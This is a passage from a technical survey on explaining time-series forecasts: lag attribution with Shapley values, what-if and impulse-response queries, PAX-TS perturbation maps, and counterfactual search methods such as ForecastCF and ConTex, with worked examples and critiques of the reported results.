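A small example shows where the 50% comes from. Suppose a model forecasts the average of two copies, both 104, and a removed copy is replaced by the reference value of 100. If the outcome is 104, the squared error is 0 with both copies, 4 with one and 16 with neither. Removing either copy alone raises the error by 4, so together they are credited with 8, half of their joint value of 16. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the copies. The first copy added reduces the error by 12 and the second by 4, so each scores 8 and the pair gets the full 16.

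More generally, suppose a linear model weights both copies equally and its errors are unrelated to them. If the correlation between the copies is ρ, their single-removal scores add up to 1/(1 + ρ) of the pair's joint value. This gives 51% at a correlation of 0.98 and 83% at 0.20, close to the measured figures. At 0.80 it gives 56%, but the experiment found 42%.

Part of the shortfall therefore comes from squaring the error. If we explain the averaging model's forecast instead of its squared error, removing either copy lowers the forecast by 2, and the two removals account for the whole difference of 4. Removing one copy at a time still fails on forecasts when the model can switch to the other copy, as in the larger-of-two-lags example. Shapley values give the pair its full credit in both situations.

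Zhao and colleagues used TempShap to explain three kinds of model on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. Few lags stood out, and most of the profiles were nearly flat. The average lag position, weighted by credit, ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, where a perfectly even spread over positions 0 to 23 gives 11.5. No architecture consistently relied on more recent lags than the others.

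A profile can be flat even when some lags matter more than others for a particular forecast. It averages over 24 forecast steps, which can hide a lag that matters for only one of them. Neighbouring lags with similar values also share credit, which flattens the profile further. To find the most influential lag for one step, it's better to look at that step's scores before averaging.

The profiles' average positions changed little with the reference value in most cases. Using random past values instead of the mean moved them by at most 1.4 lags. Conditional replacement moved them by about one lag or less in eight of nine cases, but by three lags for the LSTM trained on exchange rates. Scoring the forecast instead of the error moved them by at most 0.3 lags. These small shifts are only weak evidence of stability, because the average position of a nearly flat profile stays near the middle even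 if the ranking of individual lags changes completely. For the transformer trained on exchange rates, the detailed shape of the profile still varied noticeably between sets of random orders after 32 pairs.

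## Asking what the model would predict if the most influential lag were different

When people learn that lag 1 pushed a forecast up by 2.4, they often want to know what the forecast would have been if lag 1 had been lower. Anyone with access to the model can find out by editing the input window and rerunning the model, and the answer is exact for that model and that edit. Choosing the edit is harder, because the analyst needs a believable replacement value and must decide what to do with the observations that came after it.

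### The procedure

1. Choose a forecast step and find the most influential lag for it, relative to a stated reference value.
2. Choose a replacement value, and decide whether later lags keep their real values.
3. Run the model on the edited window.
4. Subtract the original forecast from the new one at every forecast step.
5. Repeat for a range of replacement values.

In the running example, lag 1 is the most influential lag for step 1, relative to 100. Replacing its value of 104 with 100 gives:

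| Forecast step | Original forecast | Forecast with lag 1 at 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.5 | 100.1 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 100.16 | −2.64 |
| 3 | 102.83 | 100.126 | −2.704 |

The effect grows over the horizon because the model feeds its own lower forecasts back in. In another model the effect could shrink or change sign, so one step isn't enough to describe it. If the model generates forecasts by random sampling, both runs should use the same random draws, since otherwise part of the difference is noise.

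*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) uses the term sensitivity analysis for this kind of query. Goal seeking instead starts with a desired outcome and works back to the inputs that would produce it.

### When an attribution predicts the answer

The change of −2.4 at step 1 is lag 1's attribution with the sign reversed. The two are equal in size because the replacement value equals the reference value and lag 1's effect in this model doesn't depend on the other lags. With a replacement of 102, the forecast falls by 1.2, half the attribution.

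Shapley values can be a poor guide to what-if answers when lags interact. In the model that forecasts the larger of two lags, if both lags are 104, each has a Shapley value of 2 relative to a baseline of 100. But setting only lag 1 to 100 leaves the forecast unchanged, and setting both lags to 100 lowers it by 4.

Single-replacement scores don't have this problem, since each one is already the result of a what-if query that replaces one lag with its reference value. They suit a user who plans to ask about one lag at a time. Changing neighbouring lags together is also useful when their values are similar, as the larger-of-two model shows.

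### Response curves

Plotting the forecast against a range of replacement values gives a response curve. The table compares the forecasts of three models as lag 1 changes. One is the three-lag model, one predicts the larger of two lags, and one repeats lag 1 after a rise but averages all three lags after a fall. Lag 2 is 104 in the larger-of-two model. In the others, lags 2 and 3 keep their values of 101 and 98.

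| Value of lag 1 | Three-lag model | Larger of two lags | Repeat after a rise, average after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 97.7 | 104 | 98.33 |
| 100 | 100.1 | 104 | 99.67 |
| 102 | 101.3 | 104 | 102 |
| 104 | 102.5 | 104 | 104 |
| 108 | 104.9 | 108 | 108 |

The three-lag model's curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.6, so one query is enough to draw it. The larger-of-two model's prediction stays the same when lag 1 decreases but rises by the full amount of any increase. An analyst who tested only a lag 1 value of 100 would wrongly conclude that lag 1 has no effect. In the last model, the slope changes from 1/3 to 1 when lag 1 reaches 101, where the change from lag 2 to lag 1 switches from a fall to a rise.

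Software often averages such curves over many windows. The Python library macroforecast offers individual curves, their average (partial dependence) and accumulated local effects. The individual curve is the right one for a question about a single forecast. Partial dependence sets the lag in every window to evenly spaced values between its lowest and highest in the data. In a series with a strong trend, this puts a value from ten years ago next to yesterday's value.

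Accumulated local effects avoid most of these odd windows. The method sorts windows into bins by the value of the lag, moves the lag only between the edges of its bin, and adds up the average changes in the prediction from bin to bin. Because the edited values stay close to real ones, the method summarizes the effects of autocorrelated lags better.

### Whether later observations keep their values

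When the changed lag is older than lag 1, the what-if prediction can depend heavily on how the analyst treats the observations that came after it. This issue does not arise for lag 1, because it is the latest observation.

Suppose lag 3 had been 100 instead of 98. If lags 2 and 1 keep their values, the window becomes 100, 101, 104 and the forecast rises by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But if the series really had been 2 higher at that point, the next observations would probably have been higher too. Suppose they respond according to the same equation that produces the forecasts:

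- Lag 2 rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, from 101 to 102.2.
- Lag 1 rises by 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.32, from 104 to 105.32.
- The forecast rises by 0.6 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.352, from 102.5 to 103.852.

The effect is now almost seven times as large. The same calculation for each lag gives:

| Lag raised by 2 | Change in forecast if later lags keep their values | Change in forecast if later lags respond |
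|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Lag 2 | +0.6 | +1.32 |
| Lag 3 | +0.2 | +1.352 |

Letting later lags respond reverses the ranking, because changing an older lag also changes all the values after it. In this model the effect never dies out because the weights add up to 1, and it eventually settles at two thirds of the original change. These effects are therefore a poor way to tell which lags the model itself relies on.

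The right choice depends on whether the query is about a measurement error or a change in actual demand. If a faulty meter recorded 98 when the true load was 100, correcting the reading doesn't change the later loads, so the answer is 0.2. If the question is what would have happened had demand really been 2 higher that day, the later loads should be allowed to change too, and 1.352 is the better answer, provided that the equation describes how demand develops.

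### Impulse responses

Economists have long studied the version in which later values respond, under the name impulse response. Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, defines it as the difference between two forecasts that start from the same history:

$$\text{IR}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,y_{t+s} \mid v_t = d,\, X_t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y_{t+s} \mid v_t = 0,\, X_t\,].$$

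Here $X_t$ is the history before time $t$, $v_t$ is the part of the new value that the history didn't predict, and $d$ is the size of the shock. In the running example, a shock of 2 at lag 3 gives responses of 1.2, 1.32 and 1.352 after one, two and three steps.

Dividing these responses by 2 gives 0.60, 0.66 and 0.676, the model's weights on lag 1 at forecast steps 1, 2 and 3. They match because when lag 3 was the latest observation, the value now being forecast was three steps ahead. Jordà's local projections estimate responses from the same relationship. The method fits a separate regression for each number of steps ahead and takes the coefficient on the latest lag as the response. A recursive model can get the same answer by running forward, but if its equation is wrong, the errors build up with each step.

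Linear models put strong restrictions on impulse responses. As Jordà explains, positive and negative shocks of the same size have equal and opposite effects, doubling the shock doubles the response, and the response does not depend on recent history. A linear model would therefore predict that a rise in interest rates does the same damage at the start of a recession as at the end of one.

Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, extended impulse response analysis to nonlinear models with several series. Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, shows that the response of a single series can depend on the shock's size and sign, the history before it and the shocks after it. Potter deals with the later shocks by averaging over them.

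The same approach works for neural forecasters. *Forecasting, Causality, and Impulse Response with Neural Vector Autoregressions* (2019) runs a network forward with and without the shock and subtracts one path from the other. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) repeats this from each observed history, using the shock the model recovers for that moment so that the shock sizes are realistic.

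For an old lag, however, the later shocks have already happened, so the analyst can keep them. The analyst predicts lag 2 from the real past, notes the error, predicts lag 2 again from the edited past and adds the same error back, then does the same for lag 1. The result is what the model implies for this particular series, whereas averaging gives what usually follows such a change. The errors cancel in a linear model, which is why the calculation above didn't need them. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) gets exact answers in simulations in a similar way, by generating each future twice with the same noise, once with an altered input.

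### The causal assumptions

The answer of 0.2 relies only on the model's arithmetic. The answer of 1.352 also requires causal assumptions, because it depends on how the series would have developed. The equation must describe how later values are produced, and the change in lag 3 must not be a proxy for some other cause.

Rambachan and Shephard (2021), in *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?*, split an impulse response into an average causal effect and a selection bias. The bias disappears if the change is as good as randomly assigned, meaning it is unrelated to other shocks and to how the outcome would have developed anyway. For the generalised impulse response of Koop and colleagues, this needs to hold only among cases with the same history.

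Electricity load often fails this condition. If load was unusually high three hours ago because a heatwave had begun, it will probably stay high because of the heat. An impulse response would attribute the later load to the earlier load, even though switching off a few machines three hours ago would not have changed the weather. Rambachan and Shephard consider the most challenging case to be the one where researchers observe only the outcomes and not the shocks behind them, which is the usual position of someone forecasting a single series. Changing the estimation method doesn't help, because the choice between local projections and vector autoregressions has nothing to do with identifying causes, according to the primer *LPs or VARs*.

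Using a pretrained model to fill in the later values adds another risk. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that two such models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, tended to produce forecasts with more autocorrelation at lag 1 than the input series had, which would make a change appear to last too long. For example, if a series really keeps half of any change at each step, a change of 2 shrinks to 0.25 after three steps, but a model that keeps 70% would give 0.69.

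### Replacement values that could have occurred

A lone spike is easy to type in, but a neural network's training data may contain nothing like it, as with the earlier window 98, 0, 104. The network then has to extrapolate. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what-if forecasts, suggests that this is a serious problem. It combines simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks in which the effects of outside inputs are known. In each of the 37,665 tasks, a model is given a history in which these inputs changed and then forecasts the response to one more change. Skill is the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value.

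The models' skill ranged from 48% to 85% when the new change repeated an earlier one, but from −7% to 50% when the change took the inputs beyond their historical range. Linear regression dropped from 49% to −7%. Large language models and pretrained forecasters kept more of their skill, and a longer record of past changes helped. Skill fell even though the imposed relationships never reversed direction, which made this the easiest kind of extrapolation. The tasks changed future inputs, not lags, but there is little reason to expect models to extrapolate better when past values are edited.

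A sensible range for a response curve therefore comes from the series itself, for example from values that followed similar windows. The analyst can also measure how far the edited window lies from the nearest training window. If that distance is much larger than for real windows, the result reflects how the model extrapolates more than how it made the original forecast.

*Probing the Robustness of Time-series Forecasting Models with CounterfacTS* (Kjærnli, Mas-Ribas and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool for doing this check visually. CounterfacTS splits each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Users move sliders to change the strength, slope or straightness of the trend, or to multiply the seasonal pattern by a constant, and the tool shows the new forecast and its error. It came with trained models, including a simple neural network and a transformer, for electricity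 use and for monthly series from a forecasting competition.

CounterfacTS also describes each series by four features and uses them to plot it on a two-dimensional map with the training data. The map shows whether an edit has moved the series to a region with little training data, where Kjærnli and colleagues report that models perform much worse. Some problems may not show up on the map, though, because a lone spike may barely change a series' trend and seasonality. The tool was built mainly to test how well models handle unfamiliar conditions, and users can also train models on the edited series. The sliders reshape a whole series, so users can't use them to test a change to one lag.

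### PAX-TS and smoothed edits

PAX-TS, the method of Kreuzer and colleagues, avoids lone spikes by moving neighbouring values along with the edited one. To change the value at position $t$ by a proportion $\alpha$, it computes

$$x'_i = x_i + \alpha\, w_p\, w_a\, x_i, \qquad w_p = \exp\!\left[-s\left(\frac{i-t}{w}\right)^2\right], \qquad w_a = \frac{\min(x_i, x_t)}{\max(x_i, x_t)}.$$

The original adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid division by zero. The weight $w_p$ falls with distance from $t$ and is zero beyond $w$ positions. The weight $w_a$ reduces the edit for neighbours whose values are very different. Kreuzer and colleagues set $w$ to 2 and $s$ to 1, so one edit changes up to five values. They tested increases and decreases of 1%, 5% and 10%.

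PAX-TS then divides the effect on the forecast by the size of the edit:

$$r = \frac{\pi(\hat{y}') - \pi(\hat{y})}{\text{dist}(x, x')}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are the forecasts before and after the edit, and $\pi$ is the property the user asks about, such as the value at one step, the maximum or the trend. The method reverses the sign of this change ratio for downward edits, then averages over the six edit sizes. Repeating this for every input position and forecast step gives a map of which lags affect which forecast steps. For a window of 20 values, this takes 121 model runs.

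Raising each lag of the running example by 5% shows what the smoothing does. The ratios use Euclidean distance.

| Edited lag | Change in lag 1 | Change in lag 2 | Change in lag 3 | Change in forecast | Change ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | +5.20 | +3.82 | +1.70 | +4.44 | 0.66 |
| Lag 2 | +3.93 | +5.05 | +3.70 | +4.25 | 0.57 |
| Lag 3 | +1.80 | +3.82 | +4.90 | +2.72 | 0.42 |

The true weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the smoothing makes the lags look much more similar in influence than they are. More than half of the effect of "editing lag 2" comes from the change in lag 1. In a window of 20 values, the blurring covers a smaller part of the map, but PAX-TS still can't separate a lag's effect from those of its close neighbours.

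Moving neighbours together also lets PAX-TS detect influence that near-copies share, although it can't identify which copy the model uses. In the larger-of-two model with both lags at 104, lowering lag 1 alone doesn't change the forecast. A smoothed edit of −5% lowers lag 1 to 98.8 and lag 2 to 99.95, so the forecast falls by 4.05.

It is unclear whether the software edits the data before or after scaling them. The method's formula is for positive series and changes each value by a percentage, so a value of zero stays at zero. The benchmark scaled all inputs to a mean of zero, so editing after scaling would change many values in the wrong way.

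### Six patterns and their link to accuracy

Kreuzer and colleagues applied PAX-TS to seven models on ten datasets, including hourly electricity data, monthly rainfall, store transactions and exchange rates. One of the seven models is the naive forecast, and errors are measured relative to it, so an error of 1 equals that of the naive forecast. They sorted the maps for the 60 pairings of the other six models with the ten datasets into six patterns.

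| Pattern in the map | Pairings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonals across the whole window, typical of seasonality | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last seasonal period only | 6 | 0.46 |
| The last value drives the whole forecast | 24 | 0.96 |
| Separate regions of positive and negative influence | 5 | 0.29 |
| Almost entirely positive or entirely negative influence | 8 | 0.97 |
| Other, mostly noisy | 5 | 0.71 |

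Kreuzer and colleagues describe the patterns as indicators of performance, but much of the difference in performance comes from the datasets. All six cases of diagonals over the last period are from the store transactions. Four of the five cases with separate regions are from hourly competition data and had errors of about 0.11 to 0.12, while the fifth, on illness data, had an error of about 1.0. The same pattern can therefore occur with excellent forecasts or with forecasts no better than the naive one.

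Comparing models on the same dataset is more informative. On rainfall, five models had maps with seasonal diagonals and average absolute errors between 0.37 and 0.64. The sixth, SegRNN, relied on the last value and had an error of 0.80, so it probably missed a useful seasonal pattern. On exchange rates, however, the five models that relied on the last value roughly matched the naive forecast's error of 0.075, while TimesFM, the only one with diagonals, had the highest error at 0.083. A map can show that a model ignores older lags, but the analyst still needs to know whether those lags contain anything useful.

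PAX-TS can also edit the level, spread or trend of the whole window. For one transformer on the store data, raising the window's average or trend increased the forecast's maximum more effectively than raising the window's highest value. Raising the window's lowest value reduced the forecast's maximum. When there are several series, the method changes one at a time and measures the effect on the others. On the electricity-transformer data, one series influenced two others more strongly than those two influenced themselves.

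### From the model's response to the real one

A what-if answer can describe the model exactly and still be wrong about the system. The earlier retail example, which used sensitivity queries in Nixtla's TimeGPT, showed this for promotions, and the example's demand formula allows the same check for prices and temperatures. These queries change only external inputs, so to ask about a past demand value, a user would have to edit the data and request a second forecast.

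The table gives each input's average effect over a seven-day promotion, comparing its actual values with its historical average. The last column follows from the formula if we ignore random noise in prices and temperatures.

| Input | Effect according to TimeGPT | Effect in the demand formula |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | +1.00 | about +13.5 |
| Price | −1.00 | about −3.5 |
| Temperature | −0.63 | about −1.8 |

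All three answers have the right sign but are far too small. The effects also vary by day, which an average can hide, so Nixtla recommends looking at the daily results. Nixtla's *Advanced explanations* notes that the effects need not add up to the forecast, because the service replaces one input at a time.

Other pretrained models show the same weakness. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, simulated machines such as oscillators and changed the future force acting on them. The simulation gives the exact effect of each change, so Won could compare it with the difference between a model's forecasts with and without the change. Chronos-2 predicted the right direction but only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true size. TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS predicted less than 0.15 of the true size on every system.

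For these last two models, the cause was their default handling of outside inputs. They linked each output to the input at the same moment, but the effect of a force on an oscillator builds up over time. With 32 lagged copies of the input, TimesFM-2.5 predicted effects of about the right size, though often with the wrong shape. A classical linear model did far better on the simplest oscillator. On a scale where 1 means predicting no effect, its error was 0.02 after 256 observations, while Chronos-2's was still 0.57 after 8,192.

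Won then trained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on simulated machines, which raised its predicted effects to between 0.83 and 0.96 of the true size. The training also made its ordinary forecasts worse, raising the error on a set of hourly series from 0.69 to 0.89. *DoTime* (2026) also suggests training as the remedy. On its artificial causal series, giving Chronos-2 the changed input did not help it answer questions about interventions, but a model trained on simulated interventions improved when given it.

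In Won's simulations, models that forecast well also tended to make better what-if predictions, but forecast accuracy alone didn't reveal that Chronos-2 was responding too weakly. That showed up only in pairs of forecasts whose true differences were known, and such pairs aren't available for most real series. The closest substitute is to compare the model's prediction with the effect of a past change that someone made deliberately, such as a price cut in randomly chosen weeks.

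## Finding the smallest change to the past that gives a desired forecast

The search for a counterfactual series starts from a desired forecast and works back to a nearby window that would produce it. This is the inverse of a what-if query, which starts from an edited window and computes the forecast. The inverse problem usually has many solutions, so the hard part is deciding which to prefer.

### Stating the problem

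The user sets a lower bound $\alpha_h$ and an upper bound $\beta_h$ for each forecast step $h$. The task is then to find the altered window $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \text{dist}(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_h \le f_h(x') \le \beta_h \ \text{ for every } h.$$

In the running example, the window 98, 101, 104 gives a forecast of 102.5 for step 1. Suppose the user wants that forecast to lie between 103.1 and 104.1, so it has to rise by at least 0.6. Here are three ways to do it:

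| Change | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 only | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to the weights | +0.78 | +0.39 | +0.13 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| All lags equally | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 | 1.04 | 1.80 |

Spreading the change across the lags in proportion to their weights minimizes the Euclidean distance, while changing only lag 1 minimizes the sum of absolute changes. The smallest change therefore depends on which distance is used, much as the most influential lag depends on the reference value.

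### Four measures

The first method built for this problem was ForecastCF, which Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) presented in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*. They scored it with four measures that later papers have also used:

- Validity is the share of forecast steps that fall inside the bounds.
- Stepwise validity counts only the unbroken run of valid steps from the start of the horizon. It is roughly the share of the horizon that passes before the first miss, averaged over all series.
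- Proximity is the Euclidean distance between the real window and the altered one, so lower is better.
- Compactness is the share of lags that stay within a small tolerance of their real values.

If a four-step forecast meets the bounds at steps 1, 2 and 4, its validity is 0.75, but its unbroken run covers only half of the horizon. (The paper's formula for stepwise validity counts series with exactly $t$ valid steps in a row. Only "at least $t$" can produce scores as high as the reported ones.)

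A method that changes nothing gets perfect scores for proximity and compactness, so those two measures only make sense alongside validity. None of the four measures tests whether the altered series could really have happened.

### How ForecastCF searches

ForecastCF needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input:

1. Copy the real window and compute its forecast.
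2. Give each forecast step a mask value $v_h$, which is 1 if the forecast is outside the bounds and 0 if it is inside.
3. Compute the loss, which in squared form is
$$L = \sum_h v_h\left[(\hat{y}_h - \alpha_h)^2 + (\beta_h - \hat{y}_h)^2\right].$$
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every lag, and move each lag a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Recompute the forecast and the mask.
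6. Stop as soon as every forecast step is inside the bounds, or after a maximum number of rounds (100 in the experiments).

In the running example, the first loss is 0.6² + 1.6² = 2.92. Its gradients for lags 1, 2 and 3 are −2.64, −1.32 and −0.44, which are all negative, so all three lags should rise.

ForecastCF's loss has no term for closeness. The altered series stays near the real one only because the search starts there and stops at the first success. The search uses Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each lag's step by the typical size of that lag's gradient. In a linear model this cancels the weights, so every lag moves by the same amount. In the three-lag model, the result is about 98.6, 101.6, 104.6, at a Euclidean distance of 1.04 from the real window. Ordinary gradient steps would move the lags in proportion to their weights and reach the closest window that gives the desired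 forecast, at a distance of 0.88.

Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, which was 0.001, so a hundred rounds can move each lag by roughly 0.1 on a scale where the training data run from 0 to 1. This keeps the altered series close to the original, but the search may end before the forecast reaches a demanding target.

### Results, including 468 share prices

Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on four neural networks and six datasets. One baseline retrieved the training series whose later values were closest to the middle of the bounds. Another multiplied the whole window by the desired percentage change. ForecastCF had the highest validity in all 24 network-dataset pairings, and also the highest compactness.

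But some of these targets were easy. On daily cash withdrawals (the NN5 data), ForecastCF reached a validity of 0.995 for one network with an average distance of only 0.012, and the retrieved series reached 0.974. Most of those forecasts were probably within the bounds before any changes. A fair evaluation would also include the validity of the unaltered series.

The hardest dataset for the baselines was the opening prices of 468 S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2018. The networks took 120 days of prices as input and predicted the next 60.

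| Network | Validity | Stepwise validity | Validity of the better baseline | Scaled forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.688 | 0.338 | 0.339 | 13.7 |
| Seq2seq | 0.557 | 0.320 | 0.279 | 14.5 |
| WaveNet | 0.933 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 9.4 |
| N-Beats | 0.879 | 0.727 | 0.325 | 8.6 |

For the GRU, about two thirds of the forecast steps fell within the bounds, but the first miss came about a third of the way through the horizon. The bounds started near the window's median, which can be far from the latest price, so the earliest steps may have been the hardest to move.

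The last column matters more for anyone who wants to learn about share prices. Assuming the usual one-day scaling, it divides a network's average error by the average change from one day to the next. If prices moved like a random walk, a persistence forecast, which repeats the last price, would score about 5 over 60 days. All four networks did much worse. So ForecastCF found pasts that would have changed these forecasts, but the forecasts were probably less accurate than persistence.

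### Adding the missing penalty

Luo and Yin (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanation-Based Cryptocurrency Price Prediction*, add a closeness term to the same kind of search:

$$L = \sum_h \left[\max(0,\ \alpha_h - \hat{y}_h) + \max(0,\ \hat{y}_h - \beta_h)\right] + \lambda \,\text{dist}(x', x).$$

The first part is zero inside the bounds, so moving the forecast further inside them doesn't reduce the loss. The distance can be the sum of squared changes, which spreads small changes over many lags, or the sum of absolute changes, which favours a few larger ones. If $\lambda$ is too large, the minimum of the loss can leave the forecast outside the bounds. With squared changes in the running example, the minimum is the closest valid window as long as $\lambda$ is at most about 0.38. With $\lambda$ = 1, the forecast at the minimum is only 102.73, which misses the bounds.

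Luo and Yin tested the method on 18 cryptocurrencies, with 30-day windows and 7-day forecasts. For the N-Beats network, they report a validity of 92.4%, compared with 74.3% for retrieval and 65.1% for shifting the window. Validity was often much lower for volatile coins such as Solana and Avalanche.

These figures are hard to rely on because the paper is inconsistent about what it measured. It defines validity as a share of forecast steps, then interprets 92.4% as a share of series. It lists one pair of baselines but reports results for a different pair. It also claims that the method lowers the forecast error by 40% relative to shifting, but later states, correctly, that explaining a trained model can't affect its accuracy.

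### ConTex: learning the changes in advance

ForecastCF starts a new search for every series. ConTex, the method of Voets and colleagues, replaces the search with a second network, which the user trains once for a given forecaster. This network reads the window, the current forecast and a short description of the target (its centre, width and slope). For each lag it outputs a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, for where to make a change, and a signed strength $s$, for how large the change should be. The altered series is

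$$x' = x + m \odot s,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists lag by lag.

The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms. The first two use $\delta_h$, which is the forecast minus the centre of the bounds, divided by half the width of the bounds. A forecast is valid if $\delta_h$ is between −1 and 1. With the bounds of 103.1 and 104.1, the forecast of 102.5 has a $\delta_h$ of −2.2.

- The centre term is the average of $|\delta_h|$.
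- The validity term is a smooth version of the share of forecast steps outside the bounds.
- The closeness term is the average absolute change per lag.
- The sparsity term is $\lVert m \rVert_1 / \lVert m \rVert_2$ plus the average of $m(1-m)$. The ratio is 1 if the mask selects one lag and 4 if it selects sixteen lags equally. The second part pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

The centre term continues to move the forecast toward the middle of the bounds after the forecast has entered them. In the running example, raising lag 1 by 1 is enough to bring the forecast to the edge of the bounds, but bringing it to the centre takes a rise of 1.83. ConTex will therefore tend to change a series more than is necessary to bring the forecast within the bounds.

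Voets and colleagues tested ConTex on four forecasters and four datasets: cash withdrawals, electricity use, tourism and the M4 competition's daily series. Wang and colleagues had derived each target from the input series itself. Voets and colleagues object that this makes targets easier to reach, so they set flat and rising targets at fixed points in the distribution of the model's forecasts, from ordinary levels to rare ones. The table shows the results on cash withdrawals for one of the forecasters, N-HiTS.

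| Method | Validity | Stepwise validity | Compactness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTex | 0.971 | 0.921 | 0.447 | 16.0 |
| ForecastCF | 0.519 | 0.199 | 0.366 | 4.1 |
| Shifting the window | 0.648 | 0.208 | 0.031 | 13.0 |
| Retrieving a past series | 0.914 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 14.6 |

ConTex had higher validity than ForecastCF in all 16 pairings. ForecastCF's validity was between 0.32 and 0.62 here, compared with at least 0.995 on the same data in its own paper. The change of targets probably explains much of this drop, though the forecasters also differed.

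ConTex's lead comes partly from changing the series more. When Voets and colleagues gave closeness a higher weight and measured it with squared changes, the average distance fell from 16.0 to 5.9 and validity fell from 0.971 to 0.603, not far above ForecastCF's validity of 0.519 at a distance of 4.1. ConTex's changes also aren't very sparse. Its compactness of 0.447 means it altered about 93 of the 168 lags.

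ConTex has a much clearer advantage in speed. It takes about 0.007 seconds per series, while ForecastCF took between 16 and 108 seconds on average, depending on the target. Preparing, training and testing ConTex on these data took about 76 minutes, so it saves time once a user has between 40 and 290 series to explain, again depending on the target. For classifiers, *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) also replaces the separate search for each input with a single trained network.

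### Retrieval and plausibility

The retrieval baseline runs the forecaster on every training window, keeps the windows whose forecasts best meet the bounds, and returns the one closest to the real window. This simple method had the highest validity in 5 of the 16 pairings and tied with ConTex in 3. For the transformer PatchTST on cash withdrawals, its validity was 0.918, compared with 0.683 for ConTex. It also had the highest validity for three of the four forecasters on the tourism data.

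Another advantage of retrieval, which the four measures don't capture, is that the series it returns really happened. Voets and colleagues acknowledge that ConTex has no constraint to keep its series plausible, and neither does ForecastCF. Both can produce a window unlike anything in the training data, where the network's forecast may be an accident of how it extrapolates. However, a retrieved series differs from the one being explained at almost every lag, so it gives little idea of which differences matter. It is therefore sensible to look at both a retrieved series and a generated one. If ConTex reaches a target that no past window comes close to reaching, the result may be due more to the network's extrapolation than to anything it learned.

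Zuin and Veloso (2024), in *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, build plausibility into the search. They worked with a Brazilian food company whose vacuum system sometimes loses pressure control, which lets odours contaminate the food. The data cover 33 variables recorded every three seconds. Their method searches for paths that the input variables could follow over the next 30 seconds to bring the pressure back to a safe level, rather than for changes to past values.

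For each variable, they train models that predict quantiles of its next value. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the level that the variable should exceed one time in ten. A candidate future is a list of quantiles, one for each variable and time step. A genetic algorithm starts with 200 candidates, recombines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. It favours candidates that bring the pressure close to the target, resemble the original data and are likely given the past. The last criterion is essential because a series of individually plausible values can be very unlikely as a whole, such as ten values in a row at the 0.9 quantile.

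The search succeeded in 28 of 30 runs. In one example, the target was 5 pascals, with 4 to 6 acceptable. The search found a path to 5.87 with a "scenario likelihood" of 42.9%. Zuin and Veloso calculate that figure from how far each value lies from its median forecast, so it isn't the probability that the plant will recover.

They also use Granger tests to decide which variables should help predict which others. A variable passes if its past values improve the forecast of another variable. Passing is evidence of predictive value, which can come from a shared cause as well as from a direct influence. With 33 variables there are 1,056 ordered pairs, so at the 5% threshold about 50 would pass by chance even if no variable influenced another.

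### Changing the outside drivers

When a model also reads outside variables such as advertising or prices, the search can leave the target's own history alone and change only those. Kinjo (2025) does this in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*. His method, CET-X, minimises

$$\sum_t w_t\,(\text{target}_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda\,\text{dist}(\tilde{Z}, Z),$$

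where $Z$ holds the recent values of the outside variables, $\tilde{Z}$ the altered ones, and the weights $w_t$ set how much each time step counts. The user can restrict the search to variables that someone controls, such as advertising but not the weather. Kinjo also adds a measure of smoothness, on which a steady rise in a budget scores perfectly and a sudden jump scores badly.

For a linear model with squared distances, the best change has an exact formula. Suppose one unit of advertising adds 0.5 to the forecast and the forecast is 0.6 too low. The formula reduces to

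$$\text{change} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5^2 + \lambda}.$$

Without a penalty, the change is 1.2 units, which closes the gap between the forecast and the target. Setting $\lambda$ = 0.25 reduces the change to 0.6 units and closes only half the gap. Any positive $\lambda$ leaves the forecast short of the target, so a user who needs to meet a firm limit should state that limit as a bound.

In a linear simulation, CET-X correctly made larger changes to the stronger of two drivers. In a nonlinear simulation, where the drivers were squared, the average change was close to zero for both. Moving a driver away from zero in either direction increases its square, so the positive and negative changes cancelled out in the average. Averaging signed attributions can hide an influential lag in the same way.

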